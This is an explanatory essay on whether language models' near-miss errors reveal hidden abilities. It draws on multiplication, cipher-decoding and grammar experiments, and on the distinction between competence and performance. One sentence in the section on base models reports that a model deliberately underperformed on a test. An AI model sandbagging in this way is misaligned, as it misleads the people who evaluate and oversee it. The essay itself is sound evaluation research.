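# Whether near-miss errors by language models reveal latent capability

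## What a near miss is, and three ways to read one

When a large language model gets a question wrong, its answer is often close to the right one, such as a count that is off by one, a proof with a single bad step, or a story that needs a few edits. Researchers call such an error a near miss, and they disagree about what it reveals. The model may have the ability in question but have made a slip. It may lack the ability and use a rough method that tends to give nearly right answers. Or the answer may look close only because of how somebody chose to measure the distance. The difference matters in practice because a second attempt will often fix a slip, while a rough method will mostly produce more near misses.

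A model asked to multiply 347 by 286 might answer 99,142, when the correct product is 99,242. Long multiplication gives three partial products: 2,082, 27,760 and 69,400. When they are added, the tens column comes to 14, so a 1 has to be carried into the hundreds. Omitting that carry and doing everything else correctly gives 99,142. A teacher who saw this error in a pupil's work would conclude that the pupil had dropped the carry. The same conclusion about a language model needs more evidence, because the model may not have used long multiplication at all.

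### How a model arrives at an answer

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or short runs of digits. Models split numbers differently. Llama 3 treats 347 as a single token, while the Qwen models use one token per digit (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026, *Close enough?*). According to *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 splits a long number into groups of three digits from the left, so 99242, written without its comma, becomes 992 followed by 42. For such a model, the error in 99142 is one wrong token, 991 instead of 992.

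Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, the program picks a token according to those probabilities (sampling), adds it to the text, and computes new probabilities from the longer text (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). Suppose that after the digits 99 a model gives the digit 2 a probability of 0.6 and the digit 1 a probability of 0.3. Sampling will then produce the wrong digit, 1, in about three attempts out of ten, and the rest of the text will build on that error. Under greedy decoding, where the program always takes the most probable token, the same model would write 2 every time. If the two probabilities were swapped, greedy decoding would write 1 every time.

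The order of writing also matters, because carries move from right to left but the model writes from left to right. A model that answers at once therefore has to write the hundreds digit before the tens and units.

The probabilities come from training. In pre-training, developers have the model predict the next token across vast amounts of text. Some of that text contains arithmetic (Jurafsky and Martin's example is "The square root of 4 is 2"), but developers do not program in a method for it. Pre-training also scores each token separately, so a model gets a better score for predicting the leading digits of a product even if it cannot get the middle ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. It also describes a variant for mathematics and code that rewards answers a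 program can check. If the reward requires an exact answer, a model that gives 99,142 when the correct answer is 99,242 receives nothing.

Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This lets a model write down the three partial products and add them in the text, whereas a model that must answer immediately has to do any intermediate work internally.

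### Capability, competence and performance

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines capabilities as the tasks a person or system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes up a philosophical definition by Harding and Sharadin, that a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Together, these definitions make a capability what a model can reliably do under some suitable conditions, as opposed to what it did on one occasion. A latent capability is one the model already has but does not show under the conditions tested. Suitable conditions may remove obstacles but must not supply the ability itself. Otherwise the definition would be empty, because nearly any model can multiply with a calculator attached.

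Cognitive science has an older pair of terms for this, performance and competence, which date back to Noam Chomsky in 1965. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, restate them for language models without referring to what a model knows. Performance is how closely behaviour matches a standard of success on a task. Competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and an anxious student who has learned the material performs badly despite being competent. Anxiety here is an auxiliary factor, meaning something outside the tested capability that causes failure. For a language model, the auxiliary factor might be an awkward answer format or no room to write out working.

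*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the distinction to guard against two opposite mistakes. One is to read human tendencies into a model too easily, as the teacher's diagnosis of 99,142 risks doing. The other is to dismiss a capacity because the model does not exercise it in a recognisably human way. Both mistakes treat behaviour as a direct display of competence, which it never is. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue more generally that a benchmark score becomes evidence of capability only through a theory of how capability produces answers, and that most evaluations leave that theory unstated.

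### Three working definitions

Research published in 2026 uses the term "near miss" in at least three ways.

The simplest way to read a near miss is to look only at the output. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of elementary tasks, counts an answer as a near miss if it is off by one or has a single wrong element. An AI judge classified 40% of the failures it examined as near misses, and a second judge classified 32% that way, so even this simple criterion leaves room for judgement.

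A second definition rests on recognition. *The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026), a study of factual questions, defines a near miss as a wrong answer to an open question that the same model gets right when it is multiple choice, in at least three of four orderings of the options. This is a sensible but incomplete guard against luck. A model picking independently at random among four options would pass about 5% of the time, and one that could rule out two wrong options and guessed between the others would pass about 31% of the time.

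The third reading concerns the reasoning that led to the answer. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) takes a chain of thought that ended in a wrong answer, restarts the model from several points along it, and counts how often the new continuations (rollouts) end correctly. A point counts as recoverable if the success rate there, or at some later point, exceeds 0.1. A near miss is a wrong attempt that stays recoverable at every point checked. An attempt that is unrecoverable from the start is called a capability gap. The remaining failures start out recoverable but become unrecoverable partway through.

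These tests can disagree about a single error. For example, a model might write out the partial products of 347 × 286 correctly, but drop a carry when adding them and answer 99,142 instead of 99,242. The error is a near miss by the output test because only one digit is wrong. Given the options 99,242, 99,142, 98,242 and 99,252, the model might repeat the faulty addition and pick 99,142 regardless of their order, so the error fails the recognition test. When restarted before the addition, the model might reach 99,242 in six of eight continuations, but in none when restarted after the faulty sum. The error then also fails the recoverability test, because the model could no longer reach the right answer after an identifiable step.

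An answer can also have many wrong digits but count as a near miss on the other two tests. If the correct answer is 99,242, an answer of 71,902 has four wrong digits, but the model that gave it might recognise 99,242 in a list and reach it in three of eight continuations from every point in its response. The term "near miss" therefore means little unless the test is specified.

### Two invented models that give the same answer

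Two hypothetical models try to compute 347 × 286. The first, the slipping multiplier, carries out a real multiplication procedure imperfectly. The second, the estimator, works out only that the five-digit answer begins with 99 and ends in 2. It fills in the two middle digits at random, so it has 100 equally likely candidates. One is correct, 18 have one wrong digit (nine for each middle position), and 81 have both middle digits wrong.

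| Answer to 347 × 286 | Slipping multiplier | Estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70% | 1% |
| One digit off | 20% | 18% |
| Further off | 10% | 81% |

Both can produce 99,142. Suppose an observer sees one answer, does not know which model gave it, and starts with even odds. If the answer has one wrong digit, the probability that it came from the slipping multiplier rises only from 50% to about 53%, because two pieces of evidence nearly cancel. A wrong answer favors the estimator by 3.3 to 1, since the estimator is wrong 99% of the time and the multiplier only 30%. Among wrong answers, a close one favors the multiplier by 3.7 to 1, since two thirds of the multiplier's errors are one digit off, against 18 in 99 of the estimator's. A single right answer would have raised the probability of the multiplier to about 99%.

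The result depends heavily on how accurate we assume the rough method is. If the estimator can work out only the first and last digits, it has 1,000 candidates, of which 27 are one digit off, and a near miss would raise the probability of the multiplier to about 88%. It also matters which digit is wrong. If the multiplier's one-digit slips fall evenly on the 44 five-digit numbers that differ from 99,242 in one place, it produces 99,142 less than half as often as the original estimator does, but if most of its slips are dropped carries, it may produce 99,142 several times as often. Anyone who infers a hidden ability from a near miss is therefore making assumptions about what slips look like and what the rival method could be, usually without stating them.

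Educational testing has a standard model for part of this. In the cognitive diagnostic models that Jo and Wilson describe, the "slip probability" is the chance that a test-taker with all the required skills answers wrongly, and the "guess probability" is the chance that one without them answers correctly. On this question, the slipping multiplier has a slip probability of 0.30, and the estimator has a guess probability of 0.01. In this form, though, the models use only whether an answer is right or wrong, while an argument from near misses depends on how wrong it is.

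The estimator is a caricature, but it combines two abilities that have been found in a real model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without written working, one pathway computed the rough size of the sum and another computed its last digit exactly. Together they gave the correct answer, 95. For 347 × 286, the easier product 350 × 285 = 99,750 supplies the leading 99, and 7 × 6 = 42 supplies the final 2. A model would behave like the estimator if it had both kinds of information about a larger problem but no way to work out the digits in between.

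### Slip, approximation or effect of the measure

On the slip reading, the model that answered 99,142 has the capability, and something else caused the error. Errors with a recognisable cause support this reading. Bie and colleagues found that wrong sums by several leading models of 2025 often differed from the correct ones by a missed or false carry, at positions that looked roughly random.

On the approximation reading, the model never carried out the procedure that yields 99,242 and instead used a method that estimates the answer. A model working this way would usually be wrong, but its answers would be about the right size. Bolton and colleagues tested a small model that got only 26.5% of products of two three-digit numbers right, yet across all its multiplication errors the average miss was 1.1% of the true value.

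On the last reading, closeness depends on how answers are scored. If the right answer is 99,242, then 99,142 and 89,242 each have one wrong digit, but the first misses by 100 and the second by 10,000. The answer 99,199 has three wrong digits but misses by only 43. Exact-match scoring, which records answers only as right or wrong, gives all three a zero. Choosing a measure is harder outside arithmetic. *Eye-Q* (2026), which presents picture puzzles with a hidden phrase as the answer, compared wrong answers with right ones by similarity of meaning. It found that most were not close at all, so strict string matching had hidden few near misses there.

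Several tests could tell these readings apart. The simplest is to ask the model the same question many times. In a hundred independent samples, the model that multiplies but sometimes slips should answer 99,242 about 70 times, while the model that estimates should do so about once. Greedy decoding would make this test unreliable because it can repeat the same slip every time.

Researchers can also examine the model's hidden states, the vectors of numbers it computes at each layer while it processes text. A small classifier called a probe, trained on those vectors, might find the partial products or the missing carry, or only the answer's rough size and last digit. Even if the probe finds the right information, the model might not use it.

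Another approach is to give the model a little help, such as space to write out its working or light training on a few examples, and see how much of the gap closes. If the estimator multiplied reliably as soon as it could write out its steps, "estimator" would be the wrong label, because it would have had a procedure all along and lacked the space to use it. If it improved only after thousands of worked examples, the training would probably have taught it to multiply.

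One can test for an effect of the measure by scoring the same answers in several ways and calculating how often a guesser with some stated partial information would come equally close. With the estimator as the guesser, this baseline is 18%, only slightly below the slipping multiplier's 20%.

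## The view that the capability is present and the error is a slip

A three-year-old who says "goed" cannot have copied the word from adults, who say "went", and must have built it by adding the regular ending to "go". Psychologists take the error as evidence that the child has the English past-tense rule, and either has not learned the exception or could not retrieve it in time. In 1958 Jean Berko used invented words to test whether children knew such rules. She described a man who knew how to "rick" and asked what he did yesterday. Most of the children answered "ricked", a word they could never have heard.

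People who read a language model's near misses as slips reason in much the same way. When a model answers 347 × 286 with 99,142, they take the dropped carry as a sign that it was multiplying. But the case for the child's rule also rests on Berko's separate test, which a child without the rule would fail, and a single wrong answer provides no such test of the model.

Even with that test, psychologists disagreed about what "goed" shows. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a small neural network on verbs and their past tenses without building in any rule, and it too added regular endings to irregular verbs. The network could form regular past tenses, but its errors were not evidence that it used a rule. Millière and Rathkopf make a similar distinction for language models. In their view, competence depends on how general and flexible a system's method is, and the method need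 not be the one humans use. An unfamiliar algorithm that handles new sums therefore counts as competence at addition, while a table of memorised sums does not, because it fails on new ones.

### Early arguments about GPT-2 and GPT-3

In *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander compared a story written by OpenAI's GPT-2 to a dream. The story was set in Tolkien's Middle-earth and was recognisable in outline, but characters appeared and vanished, the scene jumped from a battle to hobbits in Rivendell, and there was sometimes one Ring and sometimes two. Alexander meant the comparison literally. He regards the brain as a machine for predicting its next sensory input, and wrote that GPT-2 "works the same way as the dreaming brain". The comparison favours the slip reading, since people whose dreams make no sense can still tell a coherent story when awake. But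 the argument is complete only if GPT-2 has an equivalent of waking up, a condition in which it tells the same story coherently.

Alexander later made a related argument about GPT-3. In The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had granted that GPT-2's sentences often look human, but he took such models' blunders as a sign that they cannot model the world. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* (2022), Alexander reported putting Marcus's test questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, while GPT-3 got 63%. He pointed out that five-year-olds reason worse than adults but are not missing a part of the brain. However, similar scores can have different causes, and a five-year-old does not yet reason well, even if they will in ten years. The comparison is better evidence that a model's successors could acquire an ability than that the model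 already has it.

Gwern Branwen, another independent writer, made the case more generally in *GPT 3* (2020), arguing that sampling from a model can prove that it has some knowledge but not that it lacks it. Branwen compares this to giving a child an IQ test. Hardly anyone gets a high score by accident, but a child can easily get a low one by being frightened of the psychologist. GPT-3, for example, scored below chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, but better prompts raised its score above 70%. Its arithmetic also became much better when people wrote numbers with commas, which change how the model splits the numbers into tokens. Sampling settings can hide an answer too. A contributor to the online discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* pointed out that greedy decoding can give the same wrong answer every time, even when the model would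 almost always get the question right if someone sampled several answers and ranked them.

Both halves of Branwen's principle need qualifying. How much a success proves depends on how easily the model could have succeeded without the knowledge. The hypothetical estimator, which guesses the two middle digits of 347 × 286, has a 63% chance of writing the correct answer, 99,242, at least once in a hundred attempts. And if no number of failures could count against a capability, nobody could test the claim that a model has it.

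### Three kinds of auxiliary factor

Millière and Rathkopf argue more narrowly that failure does not always show a lack of competence. They describe three kinds of auxiliary factor that can make a competent language model fail.

The first is an extra demand that comes with the test. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model has learned that English verbs agree with their subjects. She can show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is better, or she can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. Only the first method requires the model to report a judgment about grammar, which is a different skill from using grammar. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the methods on six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 series and three from OpenAI's GPT-3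 family. Measuring probabilities nearly always gave better results. They concluded that a model's wrong answers to questions about grammar do not settle whether it has learned the grammar.

He, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, found a wider gap. On syntax, their models scored 56.1% when asked to choose between two sentences, where guessing would give 50%. A probe trained on the models' hidden states scored 97%. He and colleagues treat the probe's score as a measure of true competence, but this overstates the models' competence if they do not use the information the probe finds. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives an example of the format problem outside grammar: false-belief tests, which check whether someone can keep track of another person's mistaken belief. A model that cannot answer in the required format may still assign a higher probability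 to the right completion.

The second auxiliary factor is a limit on computation at answer time. A standard model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can take only so many sequential steps before it answers. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of Huginn, an experimental model that can run its internal state through the same layers repeatedly. In the test sentence, someone making lamps from glow sticks in mason jars needed larger jars because the *blank* were too big. After a few passes, Huginn ranks "jars" above "glow sticks". Additional passes alone reverse the ranking, which gives the correct answer.

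Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, looked for the same limit in commercial models in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*. He wrote questions that chain several facts together and made the models answer without written reasoning. One asks which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died, so the model has to recall 86 and then radon. Greenblatt designed the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. He also tried adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. These numbers are irrelevant to the question, but they give the model more tokens over which to compute.

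| Model | Two steps, no filler | Two steps, filler | Three steps, no filler | Three steps, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

The much older GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of two-step questions and 3.9% of three-step questions, and no model did much better than chance on four steps. The Gemini figures are less certain. Google does not let users switch off Gemini's reasoning, so Greenblatt counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong. He sees a small chance that some reasoning went unreported, which would make Gemini's scores too high.

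Counting to 300 doesn't teach a model chemistry, so the gains suggest that some of the failures came from too little computation. In another test, Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables of all the facts it might need and repeated the tables and the question. The model answered every two-step and three-step question correctly, and more than 75% of the four-step questions. Looking up text in a table is easier than recalling a fact, but the result suggests that the model could follow a chain of steps and that much of its difficulty was in recalling the facts needed along the way.

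The same model's performance can change abruptly. Asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died (92 + 76), Opus 4.5 was right in all 128 attempts. It was wrong in all 128 attempts when asked to name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, which is lead). Repeated sampling alone would suggest that the capability is missing. On the slip reading, the model would answer "lead" if it could write down 82 first. But Greenblatt scored answers only as right or wrong, so the scores do not show whether the wrong ones were near misses.

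The third auxiliary factor is interference, in which a model has a mechanism that solves the problem but another process disrupts it. Millière and Rathkopf use the example of small networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. These networks developed a general method while they still had memorised answers, and they kept making mistakes on new sums until further training removed those answers. Even fully trained networks can contain several methods at once, and a cruder one can spoil the result of a better one. These networks were tiny and had only one task, but if large models work in a similar way, one model could contain both the slipping multiplier and the estimator, and there might be no simple answer as to which method produced 99,142.

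### What it takes to have a capability

All these arguments assume that a model can have a capability and fail to show it. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin work out what that would mean by ruling out simpler definitions.

A capability has to involve reliable success across a range of questions. A hypothetical program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random with equal probability, could produce any text, including the right answer to 347 × 286. If one success were enough, a lucky run would give UNIFORM the ability to multiply.

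The next candidate is the existential analysis, which Harding and Sharadin believe most machine-learning researchers use in practice. On this definition, a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds under some conditions, which include the wording of the prompt, the sampling method and how much written reasoning the model can do. This allows for slips, but it also counts successes that have nothing to do with the ability. For example, a model that has memorised the answers to a benchmark will reliably do well on it. Harding and Sharadin compare this to a man who seems able to tell Ming vases from forgeries but has seen every vase before, along with its label. In another of their examples, a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34, so the model gives the correct answer without doing any addition.

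Their own definition, the conditional analysis, rules out such coincidences. It holds that a model can do a task if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. A model counts as "trying" when the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at the task, and the term does not assume that models have intentions. To check for trying, an evaluator varies the input. The output should change when the variation matters to the task, such as replacing 23 with 24, but not when it is irrelevant, such as writing "plus" for the plus sign. The evaluator discards outputs that fail this perturbation test and measures how often the rest succeed. If few outputs remain, the evidence is weak.

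The definition distinguishes a model that attempts the task and fails from one that is doing something else, though both failures look the same in a score. Harding and Sharadin suggest that worked examples in a prompt help mainly by getting a model to attempt the right task, while a chain of thought makes an attempt more likely to succeed.

The second kind of failure is a particular problem with base models, which have had only pre-training. In *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) point out that good textbooks include wrong answers on purpose, to explain common mistakes. A base model that continues a multiplication problem with 99,142 may be reproducing that pattern rather than trying to find the product. They consider it more reasonable to judge models trained to follow instructions, because that training rewards successful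 answers. A model may also underperform on purpose, as OpenAI reported of one of its models in November 2026.

### Applying the test to 99,142

Suppose an instruction-trained model answers 99,142 when asked for 347 × 286, which is 99,242. Rewording the question as "the product of 347 and 286" should not change the model's answer, but changing 347 to 348 should, because the correct answer becomes 99,528. If the model's answer moves close to the new product, it was not repeating a memorised number.

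The estimator would pass this test too, since its answers would still begin with 99 but would now end in 8. A more revealing change is to 346 × 287, which equals 99,302. This product also begins with 99 and ends in 2, so the estimator would draw from the same 100 candidates as before. A model that multiplies should shift from answers clustered around 99,242 to answers clustered around 99,302. The evaluator needs many samples of each question to see this shift, because answers also vary by chance. The estimator's answer usually changes between attempts, which could be mistaken for a response to the new numbers, and the slipping multiplier's answer sometimes changes too.

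If the model passes, there is good reason to call 99,142 a failed attempt at multiplication. But having the capability also requires reliable success under some conditions. The slipping multiplier gets 347 × 286 right 70% of the time. If it gets nearly all such products right when it can write out its working, it can multiply, and 99,142 was a slip. If 70% is the best it does under any conditions, whether it can multiply depends on how much reliability one requires, and Harding and Sharadin set no general threshold. A model that attempts multiplication but gets only 2% of products right under every condition tested cannot multiply, however close its wrong answers are.

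### When "it was only performance" is a fair defence

The competence-performance distinction can excuse any failure. According to the blog post *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality*, a failure by GPT-3 proves only that the prompt did not work. One could defend UNIFORM in the same way.

The linguist Roni Katzir argued the opposite in 2023, saying that a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence and that extra time and resources do not help it. Hu and Levy take his reasoning to be that the same model, given the same text, always computes the same probabilities, so nothing can make its behaviour differ from its competence. Greenblatt's results count against the claim about resources, because models did better when they had more tokens over which to compute. Other linguists have used the distinction between competence and behaviour to dismiss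 language models as irrelevant to theories of linguistic competence. Millière considers that conclusion premature in *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024).

Someone who claims that an error was only a failure of performance makes a testable claim if they name the factor responsible and predict that the model will recover without it. Millière and Rathkopf describe one such case. A study had found that people did better than language models at making verbs agree with their subjects across nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

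Other proposed remedies have worked less well. After critics mocked GPT-3 for giving serious answers to nonsense questions, one of its defenders wrote a prompt that told it to answer them with "Yo be real". Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, tried a version that also allowed "I don't know" and included three more examples. GPT-3 sometimes answered "Yo be real" to meaningful questions and "I don't know" to many easy ones. When Davis repeated some of the questions with the original prompt, GPT-3 gave wrong answers to the ones it had answered with "I don't know". The test was small, but it suggests that GPT-3's problems went beyond an inability to dismiss nonsense.

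It can also be unclear whether a factor lies outside the ability. In one kind of letter puzzle, ABC becomes ABE and the solver has to say what MNO becomes (MNQ). Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person at puzzles of this kind. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then scrambled the alphabet, and the models did worse, which they took as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool. Researchers can test part of this reply by giving a model a tool that counts. But test scores can't settle whether counting is part of analogical reasoning, because that is a question about the concept. Millière and Rathkopf count a factor as auxiliary only if it is conceptually independent of the ability under test.

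By that standard, carrying is part of multiplication, not an auxiliary factor. Anyone who calls 99,142 a slip has to explain why the model lost the carry. Perhaps it had to write the hundreds digit before working out the tens. If so, it should get the product right when it can write out the partial products and add them from right to left. Swapping the numbers should also help if the model follows the school method. The partial products of 286 × 347 are 2,002, 11,440 and 85,800, and their tens digits add up to only 4, so there is no carry into the hundreds to lose. If the model still tends to answer 99,142 after the swap, the diagnosis of a lost carry is probably wrong.

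*Agentic Large Language Models* describes a result that is hard to classify as either a slip or a missing capability. GPT-4 decoded messages in a simple code correctly 51% of the time when the message was a likely English sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. GPT-4 may have been able to decode, with its tendency to predict likely text interfering. Or it may have decoded only roughly and filled the gaps with likely words, which would give the right answer mainly when the message was likely. If GPT-4 decoded unlikely sentences reliably under some other condition, that would favour the first explanation. Later reasoning models do much better on such tasks, but they are different models, and their accuracy still depends on how likely the answer text is.

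## The view that the model only approximates the capability

In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel complained that computer scientists treated each early success as a first step towards a goal they were certain to reach. He called this the first-step fallacy. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus later compared it to climbing a hill and expecting to reach the sky if you keep going. In 2021 Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, revived the argument against treating success at narrow tasks as progress towards general intelligence.

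Near misses can make a model seem to be learning to multiply when it is only getting better at estimating products. Suppose that one version of the model is off by 10,000 on 347 × 286, the next by 1,000 and the next by 100. Each version could be estimating the product more precisely than the last, without ever carrying a digit.

In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell calls AI an "alien intelligence" and offers Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s, as a cautionary tale. Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was watching the questioner, whose posture changed slightly when the taps reached the right number. If a questioner relaxed a moment early, Hans would have stopped one tap short, and an audience would have mistaken this for a counting error even though Hans was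 not counting.

### Consistent errors from a wrong procedure

Research on schoolchildren supports a more specific version of the argument. In 1978 John Seely Brown and Richard Burton showed that many subtraction errors that look careless come from faithfully following a faulty procedure. A child with one common fault, or "bug", takes the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top, and so never borrows.

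For 342 − 117, such a child writes 235. The right answer is 225, so only one digit is wrong. A child who borrows for the units but forgets to reduce the tens digit also writes 235, so this answer does not show whether a child can borrow. The two children give different answers to 342 − 118, which equals 224. The forgetful child writes 234, and the child who never borrows writes 236.

Some language models make errors that are just as patterned. Bolton and colleagues found that when Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit of a product wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one 92.7% of the time, against about 44% by chance. For 347 × 286, which is 99,242, that means errors like 99,222 or 99,262, but rarely 99,232. Dropping a carry of 1 would change the digit's parity, so it cannot explain most of these errors. The model seems to have computed whether the digit was odd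 or even, but not its exact value.

However, the pattern did not hold across all columns or models. In the highest columns, most errors were off by one, as a faulty carry would produce. Llama and Gemma models of similar size preserved parity no more often than chance. All the models had to answer immediately, so the results apply only to arithmetic without written working.

### Why a text predictor would favour likely answers

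People who hold the approximation view also have an explanation of why language models would be prone to it. Pre-training teaches a model how answers depend on questions, but also how common each answer is in text generally. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, set this out with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

The factor P(question | answer) measures how well an answer fits the question, and P(answer) measures how likely the answer is as a piece of text, regardless of the question. If a model has learned the task perfectly, every wrong answer has a fit of zero, so it makes no difference how common that answer is. When learning is imperfect, several answers fit to some degree, and the more common ones become more likely. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models should behave as if they calculated the two factors separately,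 not that they actually do.

One of their examples is the sentence "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", which they wrote in a simple code and asked GPT-4 to decode. GPT-4 ended it with "own". If its decoding favoured "owl" by 20 to 1, but ordinary English favoured "own" in that position by 1,000 to 1, the two together would favour "own" by 50 to 1. The answer has only one wrong letter, but a random slip in decoding would be just as likely to produce "owt" or "owb" as "own".

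If this is how models produce near misses, their errors should tend towards likely text. The models should also do worse when someone changes a familiar task without making it harder, and may answer the familiar version instead. Their success should collapse on long problems, because the longer a problem is, the less of it a model will have seen before.

### The cipher experiments

McCoy and colleagues tested the first two of these predictions on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using eleven tasks. Their main example was the shift cipher, a code that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. They took 100 sentences from a news site, made a second set by swapping in unlikely words, and made a third by shuffling the words of the second. With a 13-place shift, GPT-4's decoding accuracy fell from 51% on the ordinary sentences to 13% on the shuffled ones, the drop mentioned earlier. When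 the researchers changed a single word, as with "owl", both models restored the expected word more often than they wrote the correct one.

They also compared common versions of tasks with rare ones. The formula 9/5 × *n* + 32 is common because it converts Celsius to Fahrenheit.

| Task given to GPT-4 | Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | 3 places | 76% | 2 places | 2% |
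| Join one letter from each word | First letters | 76% | Second letters | 3% |
| Apply a formula | 9/5 × *n* + 32 | 33% | 7/5 × *n* + 31 | 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical | 80% | Reverse alphabetical | 32% |

GPT-4 also scored 82% on a one-place shift. A person who could undo shifts of one and three places would be unlikely to fail at two. Sorting numbers is a useful control because ascending and descending order are about equally common in web text. GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending order.

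GPT-4's near misses came mostly on letter-shift ciphers it had partly learned. With a 13-place shift, its answers were on average 3.4 single-character edits from the correct ones. With a 10-place shift, the average was 68.4, and GPT-4 sometimes gave famous lines instead, including the opening of "To be or not to be". The near misses were therefore evidence of what it had learned, but not of a general ability to shift letters.

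These tests used plain prompts without step-by-step working, and McCoy and colleagues argued only that rare versions are harder for models, not that models cannot do them. Later work supports that narrower claim. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The model joined second letters correctly 99.9% of the time and did about as well on the other rare versions as on the common ones. But gaps reappeared on harder tasks, such as sorting words that all began with "i". Its decoding accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely, and it used more tokens on the unlikely ones.

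This is weaker evidence against o1 than it would be against a calculator. People also copy a sentence more accurately than a jumble of words, and nobody concludes that they cannot copy. o1's results do show that likelihood can still cause errors in a model that handles rare versions of a task well.

Better prompts also improve decoding. *Strategy-Induct* (2026), which describes a way to generate task instructions automatically, found that these instructions helped most on uncommon shifts, possibly because they explained how to continue past the end of the alphabet. Since the instructions may have supplied that part of the procedure, the gain does not show that the models already had it.

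### Matching fragments of solved problems

A model might also get close by piecing together parts of problems it has seen solved. How far this can take it depends on which digits of an answer have shortcuts. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) sets out the full calculation column by column. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0, and call them *a* and *b*. Column *k* then collects every product of two digits whose positions add up to *k*, plus the carry *r* from the column before:

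*s*ₖ = Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ over all *i* + *j* = *k*

The digit to write is the last digit of *s*ₖ + *r*ₖ₋₁, and the rest becomes the next carry. For 347 × 286 this gives:

| Column | Digit products | Total with carry | Digit written | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 42 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| Tens | 56 + 24 | 84 | 4 | 8 |
| Hundreds | 14 + 32 + 18 | 72 | 2 | 7 |
| Thousands | 8 + 24 | 39 | 9 | 3 |
| Ten thousands | 6 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

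The hypothetical estimator can get the leading 99 and the final 2 by shortcuts. But the hundreds digit depends on six of the nine products and on two carries, so no shortcut produces it. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that models struggle with middle digits. It also cites a study in which models found the first digit easier than the last, which is the opposite of what the school method would produce but natural for an estimate.

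Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, looked for signs of such shortcuts. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and its accuracy fell close to zero as the numbers grew towards five digits each. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones, even when they trained it to write out its working. Training for far longer, at a cost of $50,000 for one run, made no difference.

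They also broke each calculation into small steps and counted how often groups of those steps had appeared in the training data. Groups behind correct answers had appeared much more often than those behind wrong ones. This is only a correlation, and frequent steps may also be easier. Stronger evidence came from problems with a four-digit and a two-digit number, a size the model had not trained on. In 82.3% of the cases where its final answer was right, its written working contained at least one error. A model that relied on its working would usually have carried the error through to the answer.

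Smaller models can get stuck in a way that resembles Dreyfus's hill. According to the University of Chicago's *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, models with between two and twelve layers correctly multiplied two four-digit numbers less than 1% of the time after standard training. They had settled at a local optimum, a solution that small adjustments can't improve even though a better one exists. A different training method, which gradually removes the written steps, did produce a model that could multiply.

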